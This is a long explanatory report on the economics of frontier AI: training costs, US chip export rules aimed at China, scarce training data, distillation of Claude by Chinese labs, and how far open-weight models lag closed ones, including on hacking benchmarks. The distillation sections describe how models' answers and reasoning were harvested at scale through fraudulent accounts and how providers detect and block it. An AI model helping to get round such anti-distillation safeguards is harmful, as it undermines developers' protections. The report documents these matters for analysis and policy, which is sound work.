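A laboratory needs a large cluster as well as a large budget, because by the time a run on too few chips finishes, competitors will have released better models. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, a fraction known as utilisation. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations needs 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The run takes 47 days with 10,000 chips and 15 months with 1,000, at the same total cost.

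Training runs at the frontier cost far more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023 after adjusting for inflation. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. The tenfold rise since GPT-4 implies slower growth, closer to a doubling each year. Growth may have slowed, or the estimates may omit the largest recent runs, since closed laboratories now disclose little about them.

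In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. It later reported about $294,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage that turned V3 into R1. Taboga compares these figures with the Stanford AI Index's much higher estimates for older models: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

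DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the computing for one successful training run. It excludes salaries, earlier research and the smaller experiments DeepSeek used to choose a design. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax over later twelve-month periods. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the computing to develop V3 cost $25–58 million. This is a rough guess because the percentages describe a company's whole year, not a single model. The excluded costs don't explain the gap with Llama, whose estimated $170 million also covers only training. Some later analysts doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs.

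### Running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, fill 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. Solaiman and colleagues say inference tends to take about 20% more memory than the model itself, which brings the total to about 1.68 terabytes.

The table shows how many chips it takes to hold that much. Its purchase prices are early-2025 figures from Solaiman and colleagues, and the memory sizes of the two newer chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

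| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the weights alone | Chips with 20% extra | Cost to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 21 | $525,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 12 | $384,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 5 | 6 | Not available |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 10 | 12 | Not available |

At Denain and Wu's rate of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, twelve chips rent for $18–36 an hour, or about $13,000–26,000 a month. H200s probably cost more, because they have more memory than the H800 and because rents rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI.

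These are minimums. Kimi K3's actual file is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the number of H200s to 14 with the same allowance. Long texts take up extra memory. Llama 3.1 405B needs another 123 gigabytes to process its maximum of 128,000 tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts a million. A host with many customers also has to run several copies of the model.

A mid-sized company can afford a dozen chips, but only a few dozen organisations in the world could pay for the thousands that a frontier training run uses.

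### Chips that China may not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the originals but exchange data with each other more slowly. The US government restricted those chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. This made it better suited to running models than to training them. Chinese customers bought around 1.5 million H20s before those sales stopped in April 2025.

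In January 2026 the US set out conditions for licensing exports of some advanced chips to China. One condition is that an outside laboratory must test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026).

American rules also cover chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, has required licences for these sales since 2023. It restated the requirement in May 2026, when subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia were suspected of buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences (Quartz, 2026). Until November, however, a data-centre operator from another country could legally buy the chips and rent time on them to a Chinese developer.

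ChinaTalk estimated in the spring how much each source contributed.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |

Estimates are least certain for smuggled and rented chips, the two sources most relevant to export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Rented chips make up 36% of ChinaTalk's total, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects them to reach only a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

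Moonshot evidently trains its models abroad, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data so far. The chips in a cluster mostly need to communicate quickly with each other, not with the engineers who started the run.

### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The rule covers indirect access and adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that already has the chips also needs permission to start providing access above the limit.

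The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they report monthly. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't identify its customers.

With 750 chips, the hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than 20 months. The same chips could hold 35 copies of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The limit therefore leaves a Chinese laboratory some room to serve customers using chips abroad, but almost none to train a large new model on them.

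Suppliers and customers reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, says the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out.

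Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. The new rule was hardly the cause, since it had only just taken effect. A source told The Business Times that American laboratories' safeguards against distillation caused part of the delay, and that the rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

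Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent overseas. In the worst case, where it loses all foreign computing, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and a source put the release of Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

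### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, failed and postponed the release. Engineers Huawei sent to DeepSeek's offices couldn't complete a successful run either. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*.

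DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that most AI developers use. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has trained a flagship model this way. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The specifications help explain why inference came first. Nvidia's Rubin does 35 quadrillion low-precision operations a second in dense workloads, about 17 times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. This arithmetic speed matters most in training. Rubin has a smaller lead, about fivefold, in the speed of reading memory, which often limits how fast a model generates text.

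Supply is a bigger problem for Huawei than chip design. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, developers that have already adapted their software to Huawei's chips, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, will have a head start over Moonshot.

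### Does openness leave power with the owners of infrastructure?

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argues that users of open models remain customers of the companies that own the computing infrastructure. A programmer with a laptop can rebuild a free program from its source code, but retraining a model takes a large cluster, even for someone who has its weights, data and code. Serving the model to many people takes expensive hardware too. The paper also argues that the infrastructure companies benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements to open models.

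Widder and colleagues accept that outsiders can inspect and build on the most open models, but deny that this is enough to create real competition. Their later paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that claims about openness often distract from how concentrated the industry is, at a time when companies are using those claims to influence policy. West works at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, and would like regulators not to rely on the label "open".

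The figures support them on training. Since they wrote, the five largest owners' share of computing power and the price of a frontier training run have both risen. Universities and nonprofit institutes train much smaller models, usually on donated or public chips.

Moonshot used rented chips to build a model that ranked third in the world. Infrastructure owners were willing to rent to it, and would probably have continued if the US government had not stepped in. Widder and colleagues concentrate on corporate power, but in November 2026 a government decided who could train, against the commercial interest of the data centres.

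Their critics reply that training is getting cheaper. Most research spending goes on finding out what works, so a company that learns this from the leaders should be able to avoid much of the expense. A follower that experiments less should also spend a larger share on final training runs, and Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their three companies. MiniMax fits it, but its share falls from 22.6% to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai doesn't fit, so the evidence is weak.

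Cheaper training helps most with capabilities that the leading laboratories reached some time ago. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. People who are content with last year's performance can therefore avoid relying on the large owners of computing power at all, while a laboratory that wants to lead faces rising costs.

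Widder and colleagues' case is weaker for hosts. Any company with about $400,000 to buy chips, or $26,000 a month to rent them, can offer a permissively licensed model of Kimi K3's size, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards their costs.

Chip owners still strongly influence those costs. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power that the main chip makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the big cloud companies own most of the chips that Nvidia and the other makers have sold. If chips account for $1 of a host's cost per million tokens, a 30% rise in chip rents raises that to $1.30, and every competing host has to pass the increase on or lose money.

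## Who has the data, and how distillation spreads capability

A laboratory with enough money can usually rent chips, but some of the data that leading models learn from is not for sale. The scarce data is proprietary, has to be written by specialists, or comes only from serving many customers. Ordinary web pages are not scarce. Chinese developers can use all of the West's public data and have more of their own, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

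### Who holds the scarce data

| Data | What a model learns from it | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed text, such as books, journalism and lyrics | Facts and good writing | Publishers and other rights holders |
| Platform archives | How people talk, argue and explain things | Google, Meta, X, Reddit, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Expert-made tasks | How to solve hard problems whose answers can be checked | Developers that pay for them; data companies such as Scale AI |
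| Conversations and corrections | Which answers satisfy people and where models fail | Whoever serves the customer |

A publisher can license the same text to several developers, so the main obstacle is the price. Platform archives are harder to get because most of their owners build competing models. Taboga lists Google's web index and YouTube, Meta's social networks, and xAI's access to X and to the record of programmers' work in Cursor.

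Expert-made tasks are expensive because skilled people have to write them. A physicist, for example, might write a problem with a checkable answer. The model then attempts the problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. If each task takes five hours to write at $100 an hour, 10,000 tasks cost $5 million.

Companies collect conversations as a by-product of serving customers. OpenAI has the most paying consumers, and Anthropic has extensive records of business use, although contracts may forbid training on them. Taboga argues that competitors cannot buy such data, but a grey market exists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that resellers often save such exchanges without the users' knowledge.

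Publishing a model's weights does not release these data. The weights contain what the model learned, including some passages it memorised, but nobody can reconstruct the full training data from them. Publishing can also leave the developer with less new data that could improve its next model. When a bank runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot does not see the bank's questions or corrections, whereas a closed developer handles every exchange with its model.

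### Why developers keep training data private

Copyright is one reason developers keep their training data secret. Universal Music Publishing Group and two other music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. One of their claims covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That is about $150,000 a song, the most US law allows for each wilfully infringed work. If a developer published its training data, every rights holder could search it for their own work, which they may otherwise have to sue to find out about.

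Developers have reasons besides copyright to keep their training data secret. Licences for text usually forbid passing it on, conversations contain personal information, and a rival could use the data to train a competing model. Publishing the data would also reveal whether a developer had trained on a competitor's outputs. Because all of these are reasons for secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much copyright matters to any one company.

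The fully open datasets from nonprofit developers and a few companies, such as Nvidia, consist mostly of public web pages, code, scientific papers and machine-generated examples. They give newcomers a starting point but help much less with scarce data, such as private archives and user conversations, because an institute can't publish material it doesn't own or hasn't collected.

### What distillation copies and who pays for it

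A follower can get around part of this shortage by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many prompts and training its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model can also write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts, work that would otherwise require experts. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude.

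Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does with Gemma, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. According to RedMonk, developers who object usually cite their terms of service, because it is unclear how copyright applies.

Buying a model's answers costs much less than the research behind them. At the July 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.8, an exchange with 2,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output costs 8.5 cents, so 16 million such exchanges would cost about $1.4 million. Exchanges ten times as long would cost about $14 million, while Z.ai spent about $300 million on research and development in six months. The price covers the cost of running Claude, but sales of that size contribute very little to Anthropic's research.

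The leader loses more later, when the follower's model competes with its own. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends $1 billion to develop a model that earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. If the rival takes ten months, the laboratory makes a profit of $500 million. If distillation shortens that to six months, the laboratory loses $100 million. Had it foreseen this, it would have spent less or not built the model.

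Anthropic applies this argument to competition between countries. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, it called distillation "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", Music Business Worldwide reports. Investment has not visibly dropped so far, and spending on data centres is still growing fast. It might have grown faster without distillation, but a close rival can also push a leader to spend more.

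Followers would also suffer if leaders cut back. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) asks where the money for open models will come from and argues that, if the claims of distillation are true, these models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet cited by AI Under Heaven, Zhang said that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. According to another report, the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House. The company had already banned distilling closed models in 2023.

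Fear of distillation may also make American developers less willing to publish weights, and RedMonk attributes some of their reluctance to it. A developer can monitor queries to its own API, but not queries to a copy running on someone else's hardware.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and using software tools. It attributes them to the three companies partly because technical records matched particular employees. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

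Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI had made a similar complaint earlier that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work.

Anthropic's September report gave much higher figures and named more companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
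|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | |

The report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. If so, those customers unknowingly sent their data to an American company.

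*3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu) reports that the three companies accused in February did not immediately respond. Moonshot later told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two launches. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that Kimi K3 was mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't address Anthropic's figures, which include exchanges with older Claude models several months earlier.

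China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that distillation was common around the world, including at American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The second claim is a defense of the practice and doesn't show that the accused companies did not engage in it.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because it trained Claude on other people's work. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes this charge from Elon Musk, who owns a competing laboratory. The article also describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic of scraping more than 100,000 Reddit posts and comments in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Reddit's complaint closely resembles Anthropic's, since both companies say somebody took valuable text against their terms of use. The alleged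 use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards strengthens Anthropic's case but does not settle whether learning from a model's answers is wrong in itself.

No court has ruled on the accusations, which RedMonk calls unsubstantiated. Anthropic has published specific dates, account numbers and totals, but outsiders cannot inspect the records behind them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and wants Congress to penalise them. Even if every figure is right, the totals measure how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

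### How much imitation can transfer

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that a follower can copy everything. An imitator learns from situations that the stronger model encountered. On a long task it will eventually make a mistake of its own and end up in a situation that the examples did not cover, where it is more likely to make another. If the chance of departing from the stronger model's path is *ε* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

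1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

With a 1% chance per step and 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Chance of a departure at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

A model trained to imitate another can therefore do well on short questions and still fail at a programming task that takes an afternoon. Leading developers reduce this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Because the model makes its own mistakes during these attempts, it learns to recover from them.

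The formula overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a model can sometimes recover after departing from the path. A coding assistant that writes a faulty line can run the code, see the error and fix it. If a model departs from the path in 1% of steps but recovers nine times out of ten, it goes permanently wrong in only 0.1% of steps, and its chance of failing a 100-step task falls from 63% to about 10%.

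A follower can also add its own reinforcement learning after copying the answers. Anthropic wrote in a February post that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for this kind of training, and that distillers use Claude to generate practice tasks. The compounding-error argument doesn't apply to these uses, because the follower's model is practising on its own attempts. The follower still pays for the computing, so distillation replaces some of the leader's research and expert labour but not the chips.

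Benchmark scores are the main evidence that followers have overcome the problem. Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Taboga notes. A model that had merely memorised Claude's answers should have done badly on it. But K3 ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, another set of practical tasks, according to RedMonk. The scores also cannot show whether K3's strengths came from distillation, Moonshot's own training or its new architecture. Taboga points out that Anthropic accused Moonshot of targeting the same abilities on which K3 later did best, but almost every laboratory is trying to improve at coding and tool use.

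A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a leader's answers and one without, and compare them on long, unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. These findings support the view that distillation transfers general reasoning ability. Anthropic benefits if people believe them, though it is also one of the few companies with the means to run the experiment.

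### The defences and the delays of autumn 2026

Leading laboratories now try to make their models' answers harder to collect and less useful for training. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns across accounts, blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes asks users to prove their identity. It also protects Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers and which shows steps that the final answer leaves out. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude, cuts data harvesting* quotes the company as calling this reasoning the most valuable data for distillers.

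Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If the same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and the upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February. The remaining exchanges would probably be less useful, because the new defences mainly protect the reasoning.

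Anthropic says its defences against distillation have led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, ANI reports. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%. If this rate applies to individual requests, a customer sending 100,000 legitimate requests a day could still have up to 100 blocked.

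Reports from November suggest that the defences are slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 is one example, and an unnamed source told The Business Times that the defences had also slowed Moonshot. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is having trouble too. If these accounts are right, distillation mattered more to Moonshot than its public statements suggest.

This effect is hard to separate from that of the American chip rule, which took effect in the same month. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences should have an effect sooner, because they affect the later training that developers use to update an existing model. Restrictions on computing power matter more for the large initial training runs behind flagship models. A slowdown in smaller updates would therefore be better evidence that the defences work than a delayed flagship model would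 be. Updates have kept coming so far, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and GLM-5.4 in late November, but their developers may have collected much of the data before the defences improved.

A laboratory that loses access to one leading developer's model outputs can turn to another's. The Business Times' source said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Meta may be less willing to cooperate, since Zuckerberg has argued that American open models need fewer limits on distillation.

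## How far open models trail the frontier

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as the best closed model of three months earlier. Other estimates from 2026 put open models two to ten months behind, based on different tests and different ways of counting the months.

### How to calculate a lag

An open model's lag is measured from the first day on which a released closed model had scored at least as high on the same set of tests. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated lag this way in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models released years apart on one scale.

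| Model | Weights published | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 to 93 days. By then, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Nobody can know yet how long open models will take to reach that score.

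The two open models' scores differ by only 14 points, but the closed models that first matched them were released 84 days apart. The closed frontier rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can change an open model's lag by months.

Part of the lag at release is a commercial choice. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, so it had matched Fable 5.1 after 52 days rather than 64. The shorter figure is better for comparing what the two laboratories can do, but anyone who wants the weights should use the 64-day figure.

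### Averages and near-ties

Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, not just release days, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

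Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in only 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter test that required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

The difference in scores offers a check. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take

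8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

This is closer to the stricter figure, so four months is probably the low end of what Epoch AI's data support.

These figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September report by Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best open model that fits on a single server trailed the leader by about 10 points, and the best that fits on a single chip trailed by 23.

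### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on copies or close imitations of public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. This is harder when the questions are private.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The center used a set of benchmarks that it had fixed in advance and that included private tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. It scored 90% on GPQA, a public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% against 78%.

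To combine results from different tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability *θ* for every model and a difficulty *δ* for every task, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

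The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. These figures are based on the time between a closed model first passing each score, such as 50% or 55%, and an open model doing so.

Some of the difference may have other causes. The group's three reasoning tests, where open models did worst, were all private, so the type of task could matter as much as the fact that the questions were private. Testers also often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Its eight-month estimate is therefore good evidence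 that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of at least some open models.

A company choosing a model for its own work should give more weight to the private results, because no benchmark will include that work. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, where developers can train on public code and check the answers automatically.

### Cybersecurity

Governments watch the lag in hacking ability most closely, because it is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

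The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measures how long a hacking task would take a human expert, found that open models lag the frontier by 5.7 months. The length of task the best models can handle has been doubling in about that time, so open models could manage tasks roughly half as long. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks.

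Results for a single model can differ widely, as Kimi K3's did. Users of the comparison site Arena preferred it to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for designing web pages, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within days, the British and American institutes found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

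A single closed release can open a gap of several months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber capability.

Open and closed models can be almost level in defensive cybersecurity work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on turning reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. The best open and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison between median models depended on the scoring. At one stage of the task, the median open model led by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's original scoring but trailed by 0.63 to 0.70 under a revised version.

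### Has the lag shrunk since 2024?

A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Epoch AI later applied its Capabilities Index to January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes 2024, and found an average lag of only three months. Much of the apparent improvement between the 2024 report and Raschka's three-month estimate therefore comes from a change of method.

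Comparing estimates made with the same method at different times is safer. CAISI's second figure below comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source and method | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on its index | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking tests | 6–10 months (January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
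| CAISI, best Chinese model tested | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Raschka, lag at release | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match the first model of an era | 8.5 months (OpenAI's o1) | 4.8 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Four of the five rows show a smaller lag, but only AISI's is hard to dispute, and it covers a single field. The two models in CAISI's row came out less than two months apart. Raschka's result depends on the starting point, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

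Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each successive era of AI: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They measure how long open models take to match the model that began the era, by which time the leading closed models have advanced further. The trend rests on only three eras, and the results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek R1 matched o1's preview version in 130 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, an updated R1 matched it after 8.5 months.

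Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, fitted curves to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open models were 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The same curves would then put open models ahead, with no more advanced closed models to learn from.

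The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap narrowed during 2025, but on the 17 public and private benchmarks it was smallest when DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. The evidence supports a lag of a few months that rises and falls with individual releases, rather than one that steadily shrinks.

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At the current rate, it means almost 5. In July the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind the frontier and probably six. That was a shorter lag than for earlier open models, but he wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that each one brings more progress.

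### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public measures of the lag count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, if training ended in mid-February as Cloutier and colleagues assume. Leading labs also hold back some of their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

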